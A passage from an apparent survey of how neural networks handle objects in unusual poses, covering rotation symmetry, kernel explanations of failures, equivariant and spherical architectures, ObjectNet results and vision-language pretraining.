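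Biscione and Bowers' test also required less precise discrimination. If they drew objects evenly from the ten classes, all four wrong candidates came from other classes in about two-thirds of trials, and telling a guitar from a sofa is easier than telling one airplane from 49 others. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* suggests that this difference matters. The researchers trained networks on several views of each object but left out one category (cars, planes or chairs). When they tested the networks on matching shapes within that category, performance did not align with people's.

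The two studies also used different ranges of poses. Biscione and Bowers kept every object upright and placed the camera anywhere from 60° above it to 20° below it. Cooper and colleagues' test included airplanes that were upside down or nose-down.

Ordinary photographs resemble the less favorable experiments, because small objects appear at many angles while large ones mostly stay upright. A network trained on such photographs could learn to treat an unusual angle as evidence for a small object. This might be part of why networks made errors such as labelling a rotated stretcher a matchstick, since matchsticks can lie at any angle and stretchers usually stand on their legs.

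## Rotation symmetry learned from data or built into the network

Turning an object doesn't change what it is. A network that treats an unusual angle as a clue to an object's identity hasn't learned this symmetry. A network might learn it from examples, or engineers can build it into the network's design. Both approaches are easiest to study with in-plane rotation, because a simple formula describes how it changes a picture.

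### A digit in eight poses

Take a picture of a handwritten 5 and turn it in steps of 45°. After eight steps it is upright again. The eight rotations, counting the one by 0°, form a group: any two of them in a row equal another one of the eight, and each has a counterpart that undoes it. The orbit of the 5 is the set of eight pictures that these rotations produce. If *x* is the upright picture and *g* is the turn by 45°, the orbit is

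{*x*, *gx*, *g*²*x*, …, *g*⁷*x*}

An invariant classifier gives the same answer for an image *x* and every rotated copy *gx*, so *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*). An equivariant representation satisfies *f*(*gx*) = *g*′*f*(*x*), which means that rotating the image by *g* transforms the representation by a corresponding *g*′. Suppose the representation is a row of eight numbers, with a 1 for the direction the top of a digit points and 0s elsewhere. Rotating the image by 45° moves the 1 over by one place, so *g*′ is a shift. The sum of the eight numbers is always 1, so it is invariant.

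### Withholding one pose of one digit

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether ordinary networks learn this symmetry. They rotated copies of every picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that each appeared in eight poses, and withheld the upright pictures of one digit from training. If that digit was 5, the network saw 5s in the other seven poses and every other digit in all eight.

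They trained a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer. All three were much less accurate on the withheld pose than on new pictures in the trained poses. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using smaller steps between the angles did, and with enough angles the networks recognized the withheld pose. Smaller steps also bring the nearest trained pose closer to the withheld one, so this improvement doesn't show that the networks had learned anything about rotation.

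### Why the networks fail

Perin and Deny's explanation starts from an earlier mathematical result. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training it becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a much simpler method. A kernel *k* is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input *x* from its similarity to each training example *x*ᵢ:

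*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

The weights *w*ᵢ are chosen so that the formula gives the correct label for every training example. Poggio and Edelman's network has the same form, with stored views as the examples. In an infinitely wide network, the architecture determines the kernel, and training doesn't change it.

The simplest case has two digits, one labeled +1 and the other −1, with *N* poses of each. The 2*N* pictures can be arranged in a ring so that the two digits alternate, and the similarity of every pair can be written in a table. For a perceptron's kernel, the similarity of two poses of the same digit depends only on the angle between them. If the two orbits are also evenly interleaved, each row of the table is the row above shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix.

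Fourier analysis describes any pattern around the ring as a sum of waves. Multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix only rescales it, by a factor *λ* called an eigenvalue. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1 … are themselves a wave, the fastest one possible, with eigenvalue *λ*_N. This leads to a short formula for the error on one picture left out of training:

error = (1/*λ*_N) / (average of 1/*λ* over all waves)

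The prediction is the correct label multiplied by (1 − error), so the network classifies the picture correctly as long as the error is below 1.

The table applies the formula to an invented example with two digits, A and B, each shown upright and upside down. The upright A, labeled +1, is missing from training. Every picture has a similarity of 1 to itself.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a digit to itself upside down | 0.5 | 0.2 |
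| Similarity of any A to any B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalues, with *λ*_N last | 1.9, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 | 2.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Error | 0.67 | 2.51 |
| Prediction for the upright A | 0.33 | −1.51 |

In case 2 the network labels the missing A as a B. It was trained on B in both poses with the same label, but kernel regression has no mechanism for applying what it learned about B's poses to A. Perin and Deny point out that real digits can resemble case 2, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

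The error is smaller when the two digits look very different, because *λ*_N is then large and the numerator is small. It is also smaller when each orbit is dense, meaning that neighboring poses look very similar, because many of the other eigenvalues are then close to zero and the denominator is large. In both cases the network succeeds because the missing picture resembles other pictures of the same digit.

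Real digits don't interleave evenly, so Perin and Deny averaged the entries of the similarity table to make it circulant. They acknowledge that nothing justifies this step in advance, but the formula predicted the errors of perceptrons well on pairs of digits, including ordinary perceptrons of limited width. They then extended the formula to all ten digits, with 13 originals of each. Predicted and actual accuracy rose together as the number of angles increased, without the sudden jump that might suggest a network had discovered the symmetry.

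The theory also covers convolutional networks. If the last layer averages over all positions, the network is invariant to shifts of the picture, and the formula correctly gives an error of zero for shifted digits. Without the averaging, the network is not guaranteed to be invariant, and it generalized poorly to withheld shifts. The network with averaging made small errors on rotated digits, perhaps because rotated copies share local details. However, the formula was less accurate for this network.

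### How far the theory reaches

The theory supports the premise that more data of the same kind will not make networks reliable on unusual poses. It gives less support for inferring from these failures that networks represent objects differently than people do. People also made more errors on Bülthoff and Edelman's wire objects as the views got further from the trained ones, so relying on similarity to familiar views does not by itself distinguish networks from people.

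The theory's main assumption is that the kernel stays fixed. In practice, training changes a network's features, and Perin and Deny accept that some networks might learn symmetries this way. There is evidence of this outside vision. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), networks reliably reached perfect test accuracy once their violation of the task's symmetry fell below a threshold. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) notes that many datasets, including MNIST, lack the neat symmetry of arithmetic tasks, which may partly explain the different results.

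Cooper and colleagues' results with airplanes are harder to reconcile with the theory. As their networks saw more airplanes in every pose, they got better at recognizing in-plane rotations of the other airplanes, which they had seen in only some poses. This looks like the transfer between objects that the theory rules out for a fixed kernel.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers on point clouds, which are lists of the three-dimensional coordinates of points on an object. They rotated the training objects by limited angles, and the transformers remained approximately invariant when tested at larger angles. The transformers needed more altered copies of the training objects to learn rotation than to learn changes of position or size.

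The transformer's design helps to explain this. Its attention step decides how much each point should influence another, using a score of the form

score = *x*ᵢᵀ*Bx*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two points and *B* is a learned matrix. If *B* only rescales, the score is proportional to the inner product of the points, which rotation leaves unchanged. For example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), whose inner product is also 1. *B* doesn't have to take exactly this form, because attention depends only on differences between scores. In the trained transformers, the pattern of attention barely changed when the object turned.

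This result qualifies the claim that ordinary networks cannot learn a symmetry, but it doesn't contradict the experiment with digits. Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated objects of every class, so no class lacked a pose that the others had. Their transformers also received coordinates, from which attention can easily compute quantities that rotation preserves. The vision transformer that failed on Perin and Deny's withheld digits received patches of pixels instead.

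### Learning the operation itself

A network can also learn an operation on its internal representation that corresponds to rotating the image. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained an encoder together with an operator *φ* that represents a 36° rotation. For a training image rotated by *k* steps of 36°, they applied the inverse of *φ* to its representation *k* times. The training objective was to make the results match for two rotated copies of the same digit. At test time the angle was unknown, so the program tried all ten possible corrections and kept the one whose result was closest to stored examples.

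The training pictures covered only five of the ten angles, from −72° to 72°. Outside this range, the accuracy of the network with the operator stayed nearly constant, while an otherwise identical network without it lost accuracy sharply. Repeating an operation can produce rotations beyond the training range. Two steps of 36° appear in training, for example, and four steps make 144°. The method worked even when the network had to learn *φ* itself, given only that repeating it enough times should lead back to the start.

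Training the network required the angle of every picture, which ordinary photographs don't come with. Dinh and Deny also left out the digit 9, because it looks like an upside-down 6. They tested only digits on checkerboard backgrounds, and they don't know how many layers an encoder would need before such an operator could represent rotation in depth.

### Filters that turn

Engineers who know the symmetry in advance can build it in. An ordinary convolutional layer slides its filters across the picture, so if the picture shifts, the map of matches shifts with it. The layer is therefore equivariant to shifts. Group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, also turns the filter. Klee, Biza and colleagues (2023), in *Image to Sphere*, write the operation as

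(*f* ⋆ *ψ*)(*g*) = Σₓ *f*(*x*) *ψ*(*g*⁻¹*x*)

where *f* is the picture, *ψ* is the filter and *g* is one combination of a shift and a turn. The output has one number for each combination.

Suppose a filter detects edges that are bright on top, and a layer applies it in four orientations: bright on top, on the left, at the bottom and on the right. For an edge that is bright on top, the four responses might be 5, 0, −5 and 0. After a quarter turn to the left, the edge is bright on the left and the responses are 0, 5, 0 and −5. The responses have shifted by one place, so the layer is equivariant to quarter turns. The largest response is still 5, so a classifier that uses only this maximum is invariant to them.

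This design saves training data because the network learns one edge filter and derives the other orientations from it, while an ordinary network has to learn a separate filter for each orientation. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on recognizing textures from few examples, in which a rotation-invariant network outperformed ordinary ones trained on rotated copies of the examples.

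A pixel grid limits how exact the symmetry can be. A quarter turn moves every pixel onto another pixel, but a 10° turn requires blending neighboring pixels, which alters the picture slightly.

### Turning the picture back first

Another way to build in the symmetry is to turn every picture to a standard orientation before giving it to an ordinary network. In *Training or Architecture?* (2021), Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues measured the direction in which each picture gets brighter on average, then turned the picture so that this direction pointed up. All rotated copies of a picture should then end up in the same orientation.

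They compared this with two kinds of training on rotated pictures. Augmentation adds randomly rotated copies to the training set. Adversarial training searches for the rotations on which the network performs worst and trains on those. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with test pictures rotated in steps of 1°. The last column gives worst-case accuracy.

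| Method | Upright | Average over angles | Worst angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| Augmentation | 85.5% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| Best adversarial training | 71.3% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Turning back, ordinary training | 88.0% | 84.1% | 68.6% |
| Turning back and augmentation | 85.4% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

Augmentation nearly doubled average accuracy, but more than half the pictures still had at least one angle that caused an error. Turning the pictures back gave higher average and worst-case accuracy. With perfect pictures, this method would make the two equal, so the remaining gap of 10 to 16 points comes from imperfections such as pixel blending. Every method also lost accuracy on upright pictures.

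### Rotation in three dimensions

Networks can also have built-in symmetry to rotation in depth if their input is three-dimensional. Rotating a point cloud multiplies the coordinates of every point by the same matrix and leaves the distances between points unchanged. Some networks describe each part of the surface relative to axes attached to the surface. These axes turn with the object, so the description is invariant. Other networks use units called vector neurons, which each hold a three-dimensional vector that turns with the object, making the network equivariant.

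A spherical convolutional network processes images that cover a whole sphere, such as those from a 360-degree camera. It rotates a filter over the sphere and records how well the filter matches the image at each three-dimensional rotation, whereas an ordinary convolutional network slides a filter across a flat image.

No single operation on a photograph can represent every three-dimensional rotation of the object in it, because different objects can produce the same picture. A mug with its handle hidden behind it looks the same as a mug without a handle until both are turned around. Howell, Klee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* that, of all three-dimensional rotations, only those in the plane of the image act on the image itself.

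### Lifting a photograph onto a sphere

Some networks get around this by moving what they extract from a photograph onto a sphere, which can turn in any direction. In 2022, Klee, Biza and colleagues, in *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images*, used an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, as a rough sphere. Their network works in these steps:

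1. A convolutional encoder with built-in symmetry to quarter turns produces a grid of features from the picture.
2. The network copies these features onto the side of the icosahedron that faces the camera, and leaves the far side empty.
3. It compares the result with a learned pattern covering the whole icosahedron, in each of the solid's 60 rotations.
4. To estimate pose, it finds the rotation that matches best and refines it. To name the object, it combines the 60 results into one that no longer depends on the rotation.

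The learned pattern can contain information about surfaces hidden from the camera, but this information comes from other training pictures rather than the photograph.

Klee and colleagues rendered objects from 40 categories in random orientations and had networks of similar size name each object from a single gray picture. An ordinary convolutional network was right 70.0% of the time. Building in symmetry to quarter turns in the image plane raised accuracy to 75.1%, and adding the icosahedron's three-dimensional symmetry raised it to 76.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from symmetry in the image plane. The training pictures also showed objects in random orientations, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method would help a network that has seen objects only in ordinary poses.

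The three-dimensional part mattered much more for estimating pose. With 15 training views of each object, the typical error was 16.7° with the icosahedral comparison and 45.5° without it. With 60 views, the errors were 13.5° and 18.3°. Built-in symmetry thus made up for missing views and helped less as the training data covered more of them.

Their 2023 method replaces the icosahedron with a smooth sphere. Each point (*x*, *y*, *z*) on the near half takes the feature at position (*x*, *y*) in the picture, as if the picture were draped over a ball. The network then gives a probability for every orientation. If a mug's handle is out of sight, the network can spread the probability over all the directions the handle might point.

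On PASCAL3D+, a set of real photographs in 12 categories, Klee and colleagues' method had a median error of 9.8°, compared with 10.1° for the best earlier method they list. The result varied by about 0.4° between training runs, so the difference is hardly an improvement. The advantage was clearer with little data. On pictures of simple solids such as cubes and cones, a method without built-in symmetry did better when it had 100,000 training pictures of each solid, but far worse when both methods had 10,000. The spherical layers also require a lot of computation, because the number of operations grows with the square of the level of detail.

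Howell and colleagues let the network learn how to place features on the sphere, including the far side. They required only that rotating the image in its own plane rotate the sphere to match. The median error on PASCAL3D+ fell to 9.2° but was 10.2° with a smaller encoder.

None of these networks is guaranteed to be equivariant to rotation in depth, because only the layers that work on the sphere have that guarantee. The encoder must learn from examples to produce rotated versions of the same features for two views of a chair. If it places the features of an unfamiliar view incorrectly, the later layers rotate the wrong features.

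### Architecture against augmentation

Augmentation needs no special architecture and works for changes that have no simple mathematical description. Perin and Deny also cite theoretical results showing that groups of networks become equivariant, even on new kinds of input, if they train on every transformation of every example. Unlike built-in symmetry, augmentation generally requires a training set that covers the whole range of angles that will appear in use.

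*Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for building symmetry into networks. It derives a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, and the limit is lower for networks with the data's symmetries built in. Much of the earlier theory assumed that every transformed version of an input is equally common. The new result doesn't need this assumption, which photographs violate because upright buses far outnumber overturned ones.

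The most thorough recent comparison, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027; published online November 2026), tested ten architectures on five collections of objects represented as point clouds. The three architectures with built-in rotation invariance had internal representations that hardly changed when an object turned, but in four of the five collections they were among the most sensitive to noise in the positions of the points.

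The team then retrained all ten with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

loss = classification loss + 0.5 × Σ (1 − cos(*z*, *z*′))

Here *z* is the network's representation of the original object and *z*′ is its representation of an altered copy. The sum covers a rotated copy, a copy with noise and a copy with part of the surface missing. The cosine is 1 when *z* and *z*′ point in the same direction, so the extra term penalizes the network for representing the copies differently from the original.

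They tested the retrained networks on ModelNet40-C, an independently designed set with 15 kinds of damage to point clouds. In each of three training runs, the best standard network and the best rotation-invariant network were within 2.5 percentage points of each other. In one run, the standard network PointMLP rose from 76.2% to 82.3%, and the rotation-invariant network RIConv++ rose from 77.5% to 82.3%.

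This result is weaker evidence about rotation than it seems, because accuracy rose mainly on objects with missing surfaces and fell by an average of 1.3 points on rotated objects. The two largest gains, 13.4 and 10.5 points, were on kinds of damage that resemble the missing surfaces in training. Training on the same altered copies without the extra term produced the same large gains but lowered accuracy on rotation and some other changes by 5 to 6 points. The gains therefore came from the copies, and the extra term limited the losses.

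For a separate test of accuracy through full circles of rotation, Chowdhury and colleagues retrained five standard networks with a much wider range of rotations. The networks' accuracy then hardly depended on the angle, but it stayed below that of RIConv++, by 3.7 points on average for PointMLP and 10.4 for PointNet++, the weakest of the five. The gap for PointNet++ was already 10.3 points with no rotation, so it reflects a general loss of accuracy from training on so many angles. For another network, DGCNN, accuracy on undamaged objects fell from 95.0% to 84.7%.

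With point clouds, training can bring a standard network close to one with built-in symmetry, though with some loss of accuracy. For photographs, the choice between training and built-in symmetry exists only for in-plane rotation, where Gandikota and colleagues got their highest worst-case score by combining the two. When an object rotates in depth, surfaces hidden in the photograph come into view, and neither rotating a network's filters nor altering the photograph reveals them.

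## Larger datasets and vision-language pretraining

The fourth premise of the argument is that more training data of the same kind does not remove the loss of accuracy on unusual poses. This could be false, because photographs of the same kind of object from other angles show surfaces that are hidden in a single photograph. With enough of them, an ordinary network might learn to recognize the object in any pose. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in random rotations, provides the longest record for testing the premise, because researchers have tried new networks on it since 2019.

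### ObjectNet scores since 2019

In 2019, ResNet-152 scored 29% on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The encoders in the table below were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, from 400 million for CLIP to several billion for most of the others. They classified pictures "zero-shot", by matching them to the written names of the categories without extra training for the test. The scores for CLIP and DINOv3 come from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

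| Year | Encoder | ObjectNet, 113 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CLIP | 72.3% | 76.6% |
| 2021 | BASIC | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 82.7% | 86.3% |
| 2023 | LiT-22B | 87.6% | 85.9% |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder | 88.2% | 85.4% |
| 2025 | DINOv3 with added text encoder | 80.5% | 82.3% |

DINOv3 learned from images alone. Siméoni and colleagues added the text encoder afterwards so that it could match pictures to names.

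ObjectNet scores have hardly changed since April 2025, at least among encoders that anyone can download. *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces an encoder from Mistral, compares such models under one procedure. Perception Encoder still ranked first in November 2026, with 86.8%, followed by SigLIP 2 with 85.9%. Clipstral scored 84.0%. The comparison leaves out closed models, which may do better.

### What the scores leave open

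Perception Encoder is more accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but unusual poses may still reduce its accuracy. The ImageNet scores in the table cover all 1,000 classes, including dog breeds that are hard to tell apart, whereas Barbu and colleagues compared the same 113 classes in both collections. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder scored 79.0%. To measure any remaining loss, researchers would need its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the 113 shared classes alone.

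The result also depends on how researchers turn an encoder's output into a label. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear readout on ImageNet photographs instead of using written category names. With this readout, Perception Encoder scored 89.3% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ObjectNet, a drop of 9 points, whereas with written names it scored 3 points higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. A readout trained on ImageNet may learn each category's usual poses and backgrounds along with the category itself.

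ObjectNet also contains only things that people have at home and can photograph with a phone, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model would recognize an upside-down bus. It doesn't test whether an encoder can make out small details either. *Clipstral* includes a separate test of this with large photographs. Every encoder scored within 10 points of chance, while people were right 98.6% of the time.

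These scores are averages over 50 rotations, so a network can score well even if it fails completely on a few of them. For example, suppose every rotation had the same number of photographs, and a network got every photograph wrong in five rotations and 98% right in the other 45. Its average would be 0.9 × 98% = 88.2%, the same as Perception Encoder's.

### Data or language

CLIP was trained on many more images than earlier classifiers were. The images came from all over the web, and CLIP learned from their captions with a different training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out which of these differences made CLIP more robust.

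Comparing ObjectNet scores directly would not answer this, because networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on ObjectNet too. Fang and colleagues therefore used effective robustness, which is how far a network's accuracy on a new test exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − *β*(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function *β* is a curve fitted to the scores of networks trained on ImageNet. Most of these networks lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, the newer set of test photographs, while CLIP loses about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 69% on ImageNetV2. The curve predicts about 63%, so the model's effective robustness is about 6 points.

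Earlier studies tested the effect of dataset size by training networks on random subsets of one collection. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, smaller subsets reduced accuracy but did not change effective robustness. Training on more images from the same source therefore improves networks' ObjectNet scores only as much as their higher ImageNet scores would predict.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of language by finding the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs to this text and another, with the same image encoder, to predict the photographs' labels. On most of the new tests, both networks stayed close to the curve for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and neither came near CLIP's robustness. Starting with CLIP's trained text encoder made the text-matching network more accurate but not more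 robust.

The network trained on captions scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, so this result might not hold for stronger networks. Fang and colleagues ran a second experiment with YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that does make CLIP-style networks more robust. They first trained an encoder on the images alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new tests. A CLIP-style network trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

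Rewording the category names in more than a hundred ways produced no real gain in robustness, and networks trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's were about as fragile as ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images. Captions help indirectly, by letting researchers train on web photographs that nobody has sorted into categories.

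*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question, although it agrees that experiments must control for the training images. Results from newer encoders support Fang and colleagues' view that language is not essential. Siméoni and colleagues compared three encoders of the same size with a linear readout. DINOv3, which was trained without text, scored 74.8% on ObjectNet, while SigLIP 2 scored 75.0% and Perception Encoder 74.9%. The three also differ in training images and methods, so this is not a controlled test, but it shows that an encoder can reach such a score without text.

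The choice of training images also seems to matter. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes an encoder that Meta trained mainly on pictures and videos from social media. With a linear readout, it matched Perception Encoder on ImageNet (both 89.3%) but scored higher on ObjectNet (83.8% versus 80.2%). Social media snapshots may resemble ObjectNet's phone photographs more closely than other web images do, but the two encoders also differ in design.

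None of these experiments measured how often unusual poses appear in the training images. Web photographs also show a wider variety of rooms, lighting and chairs than ImageNet does, and any of these could raise ObjectNet scores. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement since 2019 comes from greater tolerance of unusual poses.

Fang and colleagues' evidence supports the fourth premise if data "of the same kind" means more photographs from the same source. But the premise is too strong if the phrase includes any photographs that people take for their own reasons, since encoders trained on such photographs have recovered most of the performance lost on household objects.

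### Size, resolution and augmentation

Larger encoders score much higher on ObjectNet. In Bolya and colleagues' test, SigLIP 2 scored 73.6% with 0.1 billion parameters, 84.4% with 0.3 billion and 88.0% with 1.1 billion. All three versions trained on 10 billion images. But the smallest version received images 224 pixels wide and the other two received images 384 pixels wide, so only the 3.6-point gain between the two larger versions was measured at equal resolution.

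Image resolution alone can make a large difference to accuracy. When Siméoni and colleagues doubled the width of the test images from 256 to 512 pixels, the ObjectNet accuracy of a convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3 rose from 59.3% to 65.2%. The accuracy of a network of the same design trained on labelled photographs fell from 55.0% to 47.7%.

The DINOv3 family allows a cleaner comparison of size, because its smaller transformers all learned to imitate the same large network and were tested on pictures of the same width. Between the versions with 21 million and 840 million parameters, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 78.6% on ObjectNet, but only from 87.0% to 90.3% on ImageNet with revised labels. Al-Tahan and colleagues had estimated that size explained only about 5% of the differences between networks on rotated objects. Size may matter more on ObjectNet because it also varies backgrounds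 and clutter. Size doesn't always help, though. In the *Clipstral* comparison, the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Embedding both scored 80.8% on ObjectNet.

Bolya and colleagues tested changes to the training procedure while keeping the same 2.3 billion images and roughly the same computation. Five changes, including larger batches and a higher final resolution, together added about 2 points on ImageNet and 5 points to the average of six tests, including ObjectNet. Accuracy on harder tests often rises faster than accuracy on ImageNet, and Bolya and colleagues report raw accuracy instead of effective robustness, so these gains may not conflict with the conclusion that robustness comes almost entirely from the data, even though they seem to.

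A sixth change, stronger augmentation, added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. It used random cropping, changes in brightness and color, and left-right flips. None of these operations rotates an object in depth or turns it upside down. The gain more likely came from photographs with poor light or partly visible objects, which Borji found in ObjectNet. An encoder can therefore improve its ObjectNet score without becoming more tolerant of pose.

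### Fine-tuning

Fang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning, when an existing network is trained further on a smaller set of images. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) gives a recent example, in which a small version of CLIP was trained further on CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned web images. Across three training objectives, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 64.4% to between 65.3% and 66.6%, while its ObjectNet accuracy fell from 54.7% to between 51.0% and 51.6%. Its accuracy on sketches rose by 3 to 5 points, so the further training did not make it worse at every kind of unfamiliar picture. Training on more images can thus lower ObjectNet accuracy, perhaps because CC12M is less varied in the ways that matter for ObjectNet.

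Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of Perception Encoder on 17 million videos with their original titles and descriptions. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 85.8% to 87.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 83.3% to 83.2%. Adding computer-written captions raised ObjectNet accuracy to 87.5%, so most of the gain came without the captions. Videos often show an object from changing angles, which may explain the improvement, but they also differ from photographs in other ways, such as motion blur.

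### Why rare poses may improve slowly

Even a very large collection may contain few examples of a particular object in a particular pose. Suppose 1 in 10,000 photographs of buses shows one on its roof, and a training set has 5,000 photographs of buses. The expected number of overturned buses is

5,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5

If the photographs are independent, the chance that the set contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. A set ten times as large would contain only five on average.

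If a network needed 50 examples to learn a pose, the required number of photographs would grow as the pose became rarer:

| Share of photographs with the pose | Photographs of the class needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000,000 |

Under these assumptions, collecting ten times as much data only adds poses that are up to ten times rarer. Average accuracy can be high long before the dataset covers the rare poses, because they make up a tiny share of ordinary photographs. This may partly explain why even the best network on ObjectPose, trained on 300 million images, lost 14.5 points on rotated objects.

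The calculation underestimates what networks can learn if they can transfer knowledge between categories. A network might learn about undersides from overturned cars and toy buses, and Cooper and colleagues found some such transfer between airplanes, mainly for in-plane rotations. If many of the photographs show the same accident, however, the calculation overestimates how much a network can learn from them. In either case, 50 photographs taken deliberately to show the rarer pose would provide as many examples of it as half a million ordinary photographs of buses.

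### Vision-language models from 2026

Apparently no published study has tested how well the leading vision-language models of late 2026 name objects in unusual poses. Gemini 1.5's near-human score from 2024 is still the closest evidence. Newer models are stronger in general and may do at least as well, but the available results measure only related abilities.

*AdaLoop* (2026) tests models on 24 synthetic visual tasks, some of which involve folding or three-dimensional views. Across all the tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3%. On an out-of-distribution version, they averaged 80.6%, 73.0% and 48.7%, respectively. Most of the tasks have little to do with recognizing rotated objects.

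*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can recognize a scene after a change of viewpoint. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in every trial without the change and in 31% of trials with it. Fourteen open models with 1 billion to 235 billion parameters scored at most 31% after the change. The larger models were more accurate only when the viewpoint stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose from 39% to 85% when the wrong answers differed more from the right one.

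A model could fail this test and still name every object in the scene. Similarly, the nine open models in *Rotated, but How Far?* were 84.2% accurate at detecting whether an object had turned but close to chance at judging the angle. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* also distinguishes recognizing a rotated picture from predicting how an upright one would look after rotation.

A direct test of the 2026 models should have them name objects without a list of answers to choose from, and should search for each object's hardest poses. Gemini 1.5's result came from about two rotated images per object, which is too few to find the poses where a strong model still fails.

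## Training with multiple views, rendering and three-dimensional models

Researchers can render objects or film them from many sides instead of relying on finding rare views in ordinary photographs. Some train networks on many views of each object, while others search for the views that a network gets wrong and train on those. A different approach is to build a rough three-dimensional model of each category into the recognition system.

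Altering training photographs in the usual ways does not make up for missing views. For *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) compiled photographs of ten categories, such as buses and chairs, and included test photographs with poses absent from the training set. ResNet-50 correctly identified 83.9% of test photographs that resembled its training data and 76.1% of those with unseen poses. When it was trained on restyled photographs, or on photographs blended with distorted copies or patterns, its accuracy on unseen poses stayed between 75.6% and 76.2%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these methods don't help because they mostly change an object's appearance rather than its geometry.

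### Pulling the views of one object together

In *Omniview-Tuning* (2024), Ruan, Dong and colleagues further trained CLIP and similar vision-language models on 4.6 million images of about 95,000 objects. Roughly half the images are renderings of 24,495 three-dimensional models, each from 100 random viewpoints, and the rest are frames from MVImgNet's videos. The captions were generated by another vision-language model, which tended to name the same object differently from different angles, so the team gave it the correct category in advance.

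Each pass through the data has four steps:

1. The image encoder computes a representation of every view.
2. For each object, a program averages these representations into an anchor. Views whose representations lie close to those of other views count for more.
3. The program picks the five views farthest from the anchor.
4. Training adjusts the encoder so that pictures match their captions and the five outlying views move toward the anchor.

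The quantity that training minimizes is

loss = caption-matching loss + *λ* Σ max(*d*(*z*, *c*) + *m*, 0)

where *z* is the representation of an outlying view, *c* is the anchor, *d* is the distance between them and *m* is a fixed margin. The weight *λ* sets how much the second term counts. Suppose 95 views of a chair have similar representations and five views from behind do not. The anchor then lies among the 95, and training pulls the other five toward it. To preserve what the model already knows, the team left the text encoder alone and trained only small additions to the image encoder, which make up less than 5% of the model's parameters.

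The table shows accuracy before and after this training for two sizes of OpenCLIP and for MetaCLIP, all versions of CLIP trained on at least two billion images. MIRO contains images of 120 objects from all around, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions.

| Test | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ (rendered bad views) | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% |
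| OOD-CV photographs, unusual poses | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% |
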